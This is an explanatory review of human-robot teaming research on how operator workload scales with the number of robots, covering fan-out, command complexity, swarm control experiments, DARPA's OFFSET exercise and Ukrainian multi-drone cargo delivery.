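People with the planning robot reported more rooms and did better at the puzzles. In three runs without human help, the planning robot did at least as well as the other robot did with a person guiding it. The task suited it, since the robot only had to move, push doors and report. A fan-out of 2.30 doesn't show that anyone could run two of these robots, because nobody tried and a second robot would add the work of switching between them.

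The volunteers reported the same mental workload with both robots, although one took up much less of their time. *Plan or not* also reports no significant difference in situation awareness, with a p-value of 0.67, but the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which is closer to significance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that planning does not reduce situation awareness.

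*Investigating Human-Robot Teams for Learning-Based Semi-autonomous Control* (Hong, Igharoro and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment that varied both team size and autonomy, comparing remote control with a controller that had learned when to act by itself. Exploring the simulated scene took longer as the number of robots grew in both cases, but the time rose much more slowly with the learned controller. The operator also had less to do, and task performance was higher. This is more direct evidence than a fan-out estimate that autonomy not only helps at every team size but also makes performance decline more slowly as teams grow.

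### Rare failures

When automation works well, people check it less. That is reasonable if checking takes time they could use elsewhere, and that time becomes more valuable when they control more vehicles. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. Adding vehicles could therefore make operators less likely to notice a failure, even if each vehicle fails no more often than before.

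People can miss almost all such failures. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which airline pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected changes in what the automation was doing. In another experiment, an aid for diagnosing faults improved performance on the main task and on a side task, but about half the participants followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. Participants who had worked with the most automation also did worse when they had to take over manually.

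During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. It was operating under management by exception, and its crews had about 15 seconds to veto an attack, so they could stop a mistaken one only if they recognized the software's error in that time. Cummings and colleagues cite this as a case of overreliance on automation, but the displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training.

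Failures also take longer to repair if the operator has to find out what the vehicle was doing. Fan-out does not reflect this. Suppose software reduces requests from one every 300 seconds to one every 3,000, but the remaining requests are harder and take 300 seconds each instead of 30. In both cases, fan-out is 11 and four vehicles keep the operator busy 40% of the time. But in the queueing model used above, the average wait rises from 20 seconds to 200. An aircraft with a failing engine may not have that long, so the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends more on how fast someone must respond to an emergency than on the average workload.

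Using different levels of automation for different tasks can introduce errors. Ruff and Calhoun report two experiments in which participants assigned new tasks to UAVs and then rerouted the aircraft to match. Participants were faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. When the levels differed, participants sometimes acted on a false belief about what the software would do. Designers who automate only the safest steps, or who adjust the level as workload changes, may therefore lose some of the time they hoped to save.

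## Robots that depend on one another and commands to whole groups

Fan-out and the simple queueing models treat each robot as a separate job for the operator, so every extra robot adds about the same amount of work. This assumption fails for some tasks. When two robots push the same box, correcting one creates work with the other, and when a whole group obeys a single command, an extra robot may add no work.

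### Three ways effort can grow

Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by command complexity, meaning how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. The idea comes from computer science, where programmers judge a method by how much longer it takes as the problem gets bigger. There are three classes:

- Constant effort: the operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves. The same drawing serves four robots or forty.
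- Proportional effort: the operator sets waypoints for one robot after another. Twice as many robots need twice as many waypoints.
- Faster than proportional effort: two robots push one box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again.

The class depends more on the task and the command than on the vehicle. Sycara and Lewis give UAV examples of all three classes: drawing a search area, setting waypoints, and timing waypoints so that several aircraft attack at the same moment.

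On a graph of effort against team size, the three classes appear as a flat line, a straight rising line and a curve that gets steeper. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) adds a horizontal line for the most effort an operator can manage. A team is too large once its curve crosses that line. Suppose an operator has 600 seconds for each round of commands. Drawing an area takes 60 seconds, setting waypoints takes 30 seconds per robot, and robots that depend on one another need another 10 seconds for every pair.

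| Robots | Search area for the group | Waypoints for each robot | Waypoints plus coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| 4 | 60 s | 120 s | 180 s |
| 8 | 60 s | 240 s | 520 s |
| 12 | 60 s | 360 s | 1,020 s |
| 20 | 60 s | 600 s | 2,500 s |

This operator could command 20 independent robots but only eight that depend on one another, since nine would take 630 seconds.

Sycara and Lewis present the curves as a hypothesis about effort, which affects total performance only indirectly. If effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, total performance should level off when the operator's time runs out and surplus robots wait. If the robots depend on one another, total performance could fall when the job needs all of them and the operator can't coordinate them. If effort stays constant, giving commands doesn't limit team size, but other factors, such as crowding, may.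 Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues (2007), in *A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance*, point out that robots in a confined area can interfere with one another so much that adding more lowers the team's productivity.

Many missions also combine the classes. An operator may send out a whole group with one command but then have to look at the pictures from every camera, and that work grows in proportion to the number of robots. Group commands alone would not reduce the work of using the information, which, according to Sycara, accounted for 77% of the human effort in Predator operations.

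Software can limit how much viewing time increases with the number of cameras. Sycara describes a program that ranked camera frames by how much new ground each one showed. With six 15-minute videos, the first ten frames covered 70% of the ground and the first hundred covered 99%. People using the program made significantly fewer errors and performed as well overall as people without it. With such a program, the amount to look at depends mostly on the size of the area, so a seventh robot searching the same rooms would add little.

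### Two robots and one box

Wang and Lewis (2007), in *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams*, tried to measure the extra work that dependence between robots creates. Fourteen people each had three sessions of up to eight minutes to push a box along a corridor with two simulated robots. In one session, they steered two identical robots by hand. In another, they could also set waypoints for them. The third session also allowed waypoints, but one robot was a less capable model with three wheels instead of four. Participants did a simple matching task in spare moments.

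The researchers calculated a "coordination demand" for each robot. It is the share of the time between two interactions with a robot that the operator must spend on its partner to keep the two coordinated. If an operator can leave a robot for 60 seconds but must spend 15 of them adjusting its partner, coordination demand is 15 / 60 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the robots are independent, and 1 means the operator has no free time.

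Nobody managed any of the matching task while steering by hand, so coordination demand was 1 for both robots. Waypoints freed up time because both robots could push at once while the operator did something else. For two participants whose behaviour the researchers examined more closely, demand was between 0.11 and 0.23.

The mismatched pair took significantly more of the operator's time than the identical pair. One of its robots was faster, which tended to turn the box. Some operators gave the faster robot shorter paths, while others gave both robots the same path and then had to attend more often to the slower one.

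This comparison is better evidence that coordination adds to the operator's work than the value of 1 for steering by hand. A hand-steered robot stops when the operator stops steering it, so two of them would take up all the operator's time even if they were pushing separate boxes.

Sycara and Lewis cite the experiment to support their view that tasks in the third class are likely to be extremely difficult even with a few robots. The experiment doesn't test that view directly, because every session had two robots. To find out whether effort grows faster than team size, researchers would have to add a third and fourth robot to the same box. The waypoint sessions also suggest that two dependent robots needn't be very hard to control if each can follow a path by itself.

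### Software that coordinates the robots

If coordination takes up the operator's time, robots that coordinate among themselves should free some of it. In *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lewis and Scerri had 14 people search two similar simulated buildings for victims, with three robots and 20 minutes for each building. In one search, the operator set every path and the robots stopped when they finished it. In the other, the robots planned their own paths and exchanged plans so that no two explored the same area, but the operator could still overrule them.

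People covered more ground and found more victims with the cooperating robots. They spent about as much time on control as before but switched between robots more often, and more frequent switching was associated with finding more victims.

The evidence for the extra victims is fairly weak. The published p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that cooperation makes things worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to cooperation, because robots that plan their own paths save the operator work whether or not they cooperate.

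A later experiment came closer to isolating cooperation. In *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008), 19 people each commanded three "explorers", which had laser scanners for mapping but no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had cameras but couldn't map. Operators could mark a victim only if an inspector saw it where an explorer had already mapped. Each person did three 15-minute searches. The explorers could scan 20 metres ahead in one search and 5 metres in the other two. In one of the 5-metre searches, each explorer automatically followed its own inspector.

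With the longer range, people mapped more and found more victims, probably because the two kinds of robot didn't have to stay so close together. Automatic following greatly reduced the coordination demand of the inspectors and the total time people spent on control. People also found slightly more victims with automatic following than when they kept the short-range robots together themselves, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The area explored was about the same.

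Automatic following also reduced the number of robots to instruct from six to three, since an operator could direct the three inspectors and let the explorers follow. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from having fewer robots to instruct rather than from less coordination, though the difference may not matter to someone planning a team.

The researchers expected people with lower coordination demand to find more victims, but found no such relationship. They thought people's choice of where to search mattered more, and a measure based on the timing of commands can't capture that choice.

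### One command for up to 500 robots

Some robots are too small and simple to receive separate instructions. A magnetic field that moves microscopic robots, for example, may push them all in the same direction. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* describes an online game based on this kind of control. Players used the arrow keys to steer a swarm of simulated discs that had no autonomy and all received the same command. Thousands of people played more than 11,000 sessions.

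In one experiment, players used 1 to 500 robots to push a large hexagon through an S-shaped maze. Players were fastest with about 130 robots, although the researchers had expected more robots to be faster.

The number of commands is unlikely to explain this optimum, since an arrow key moves 500 robots as easily as one. The researchers suggest that it depends on the sizes of the robots, the obstacles and the hexagon. The total area of the robots and the total force they could exert stayed the same, so a larger swarm consisted of smaller, weaker robots. (Slow computers may also have struggled to simulate the largest swarms.)

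The researchers also write that their work suggests some tasks don't have the plateau that Olsen and Wood described. The maze experiment only partly supports this. It shows that a person can steer a swarm far larger than the teams at which operators reach their limit when commanding robots one by one. But it doesn't show that output keeps rising with the number of robots, because there was an optimal number and extra robots added no pushing power.

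In another experiment, players used the same arrow keys to arrange between one and ten robots in a pattern, so each robot's position mattered. They had a single obstacle with which to shift the robots relative to one another. Completion time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. A shared command therefore keeps the operator's effort constant only if the goal is also for the group as a whole, such as moving the hexagon.

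The true increase in time may be steeper than the recorded one, because the website saved only successful attempts and fewer players succeeded as the number of robots rose. The patterns also changed from solid to hollow at five robots, which in itself made them harder.

In a third experiment, players pushed an object with 100 robots and saw either every robot or a summary of the swarm. They were fastest when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and an ellipse for its spread. Showing the average position alone was also better than showing all 100 robots. The worst display was an outline around the outermost robots, because one straggler behind an obstacle could stretch the outline and hide where most of the swarm was. An operator who commands a whole group may therefore do better without seeing each robot.

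Operators often have difficulty finding a command that makes a swarm do what they want. Sycara and Lewis note that designers build in a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes that behaviour hard to change during a mission. They report an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. A program written for the task did better than the people in open surroundings, but where there were many obstacles or walls, people did better than the program if they could select groups of robots and change what those robots were doing.

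The timing of a command can also affect how many robots reach their goal. In an example from Sycara, a swarm that received a new destination as soon as the goal changed split up, and only four robots arrived. When the command came later, all of them did. Sycara uses the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that leaving a swarm alone for a while can help it. The models for independent robots assume that a delayed instruction wastes time or reduces performance, but this example shows that wait time can't be treated as a loss in every swarm.

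### Matching a swarm to its jobs

A mission may not need as many vehicles as the operator can command. Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Effective Swarm Sizes for Multi-Job Type Missions*, modelled swarms that search an area and handle the jobs they find. After a disaster, for example, a fire might need several vehicles for a long time, and an injured person fewer vehicles for less time. The vehicles return to the swarm after each job. Jobs need immediate attention, so the swarm loses any job that appears when too few vehicles are free.

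In the queueing models described earlier, the operator serves the vehicles. Here the vehicles serve the jobs, and there is no queue. The simplest model of this kind has jobs that arrive at random and need one vehicle each. If a job appears every minute on average and takes five minutes, the results are as follows:

| Vehicles available for jobs | Jobs lost | Jobs completed per hour |
|---|---|---|
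| 5 | 28% | 43 |
| 8 | 7% | 56 |
| 10 | 2% | 59 |
| 12 | 0.3% | 60 |

Going from five vehicles to eight adds 13 completed jobs an hour, while going from ten to twelve adds only one. This is another example of task saturation, as the gains shrink even though nobody in the model is overloaded.

Chandarana and colleagues compared their model with a sensitivity analysis and judged it suitable for missions of plausible size. They intended it for people who must choose a swarm's size before a mission, which seems hard to do unaided. *Swarm Size Planning Tool for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports user studies in which people who planned with such a model left a seventh as much area unsearched and halved costs. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* (Chandarana, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) found that a similar aid also helped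 people stay aware of how well the swarm was doing during the mission.

These results show that with group commands, the limiting factor can be the supply of jobs rather than the operator. They are about choosing the right number of vehicles and don't show whether a larger swarm is harder to supervise.

### One commander and about 100 robots

The largest field test of group commands was OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Two teams of companies and universities built swarms of small, inexpensive ground and air robots for missions in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one swarm during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of mixed types.

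The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had prepared a plan in several phases before the mission, and the commander signaled the start of each phase. The commander could also order "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

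To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking effort, which the researchers combined into one figure every five seconds. A figure of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) were at or above this threshold. The published figure of 3.2% seems to come from dividing by the normal estimates alone. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

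Overload did not simply follow the number of vehicles. The table gives the vehicles planned for four of the shifts.

| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | first | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | first | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13 November, 14:30 | first | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | second | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |

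The first commander was overloaded for a larger share of the time with 26 vehicles than with 80 on the same day. The shifts also had different tasks and technical problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vehicle count, but it suggests that what happened during a shift mattered more than how many vehicles took part.

Another example is the longest overload, which occurred on 17 November while the second commander was trying to get a failing system to accept orders for 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks. The estimates rose but mostly stayed below the threshold.

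On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air. The second commander launched a plan with eight tactics, each for several vehicles. Many of the vehicles then blocked one another near the launch area. The commander would normally have given them time to resolve this, but intervened early by ordering new tactics. Workload peaked a few minutes later, when the commander was checking which vehicles were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been "neutralized" by a mock enemy. In the first 35 minutes of the shift, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterward.

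The commanders' accounts fit the classes of command complexity well. Starting a planned phase took little work, although it made one of them anxious because a wrong signal could have serious consequences. The first commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles, for example because it might launch a real aircraft near the safety crew instead of a simulated one. The commander then had to pick vehicles one by one, so the effort grew in proportion to their number.

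Some targets required several robots to be nearby at the same time, which Adams and colleagues describe as particularly challenging. In the last shift, a commander ordered five aircraft to such a target, but only one took off. How hard the swarm was to command therefore depended on whether a task called for one order to a group, separate orders to each vehicle, or precise coordination.

### Why 100 robots here differ from 12 in a search experiment

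In the victim search by the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon researchers, operators did worse with twelve robots than with eight. They set waypoints for every robot and looked for victims in every camera picture. An OFFSET commander with eight tactics under way had eight things to follow, however many vehicles carried them out. Because the jobs were different, the OFFSET results are not evidence that better technology has raised the limit from eight robots to 100.

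The OFFSET robots also spared the commander most of the looking by automatically recognising printed square codes that stood for people, hazards and clues. The interface showed the commander only the most relevant finds. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the picture quality was poor and the connections were unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few live pictures, or less reliable recognition, would raise the commander's workload.

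On 16 November the second commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the visitors had left, but that count covers the rest of the shift and includes simulated vehicles. Batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemy disabled many vehicles, so at most moments far fewer real ones were active. The shift with the most vehicles had two commanders.

Other people helped by changing batteries, watching for dangers, reviving disabled aircraft and telling the commander what the team wanted next. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, whereas the victim search used paid participants with a short training session. The commanders' performance is good evidence that the job is possible, but not that a typical soldier or firefighter could do it.

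The workload estimates also have weaknesses. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value for visual effort from a model of a different task. The estimates therefore could not rise when the commander had more to look at, which is one of the most likely effects of a larger swarm. Stress raised the commander's heart rate and seems to have inflated the scores for physical effort. The 3.1% could be too low or too high, and the estimates are safer for comparing moments within a shift.

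Above all, Adams and colleagues did not compare the results of the same mission with, say, 25, 50 and 100 robots. The commanders completed missions, but nobody knows how much the last 50 robots contributed. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), the other OFFSET team, report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots at the same exercise. This shows that one person can give orders to 174 vehicles, but a result from only one group size can't show whether 174 achieve more than 100.

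### Cargo drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers now use group commands to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) that the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which makes them harder to jam. They all appear in one interface, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes.

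This job combines two classes of command complexity. Planning the routes takes about the same effort for any number of drones, but each drone needs the operator's full attention for the final minutes of its delivery. If this manual part takes three minutes, one operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, even with a hundred drones.

Staggered take-offs help the operator approach that limit. Suppose each round trip takes 40 minutes, including three minutes of manual control. If a drone leaves every four minutes, one operator can keep ten in use, with a minute to spare between arrivals. If all ten arrive together, the last has to wait 27 minutes, probably within reach of the enemy and with its battery running down. Wind, jamming or a detour could still make several drones arrive at once, so the operator needs some spare time between arrivals.

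The ministry says that the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, was among the first to use the technology systematically, and that its deliveries doubled within a month. The result is encouraging because it comes from real missions, where deliveries matter. But there was no controlled comparison, and the battalion may also have had more drones or crews, better weather, or more supplies to deliver that month. The ministry, which is promoting the technology, doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made before and after, or how many drones each operator controlled.

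The change in output per drone also can't be calculated without the number of drones. If each operator previously flew one drone at a time, adding a second with equally long trips could have doubled deliveries. If operators now fly ten, doubled deliveries would mean that each drone delivers only a fifth as much as before. The unit Lasar's Group assigns five bombers to one pilot, but that ratio alone doesn't show how much the fifth bomber adds. A battalion could find out by having the same crews alternate between one, two and five drones on similar routes, while recording deliveries, losses and the time each drone spends waiting for its pilot.
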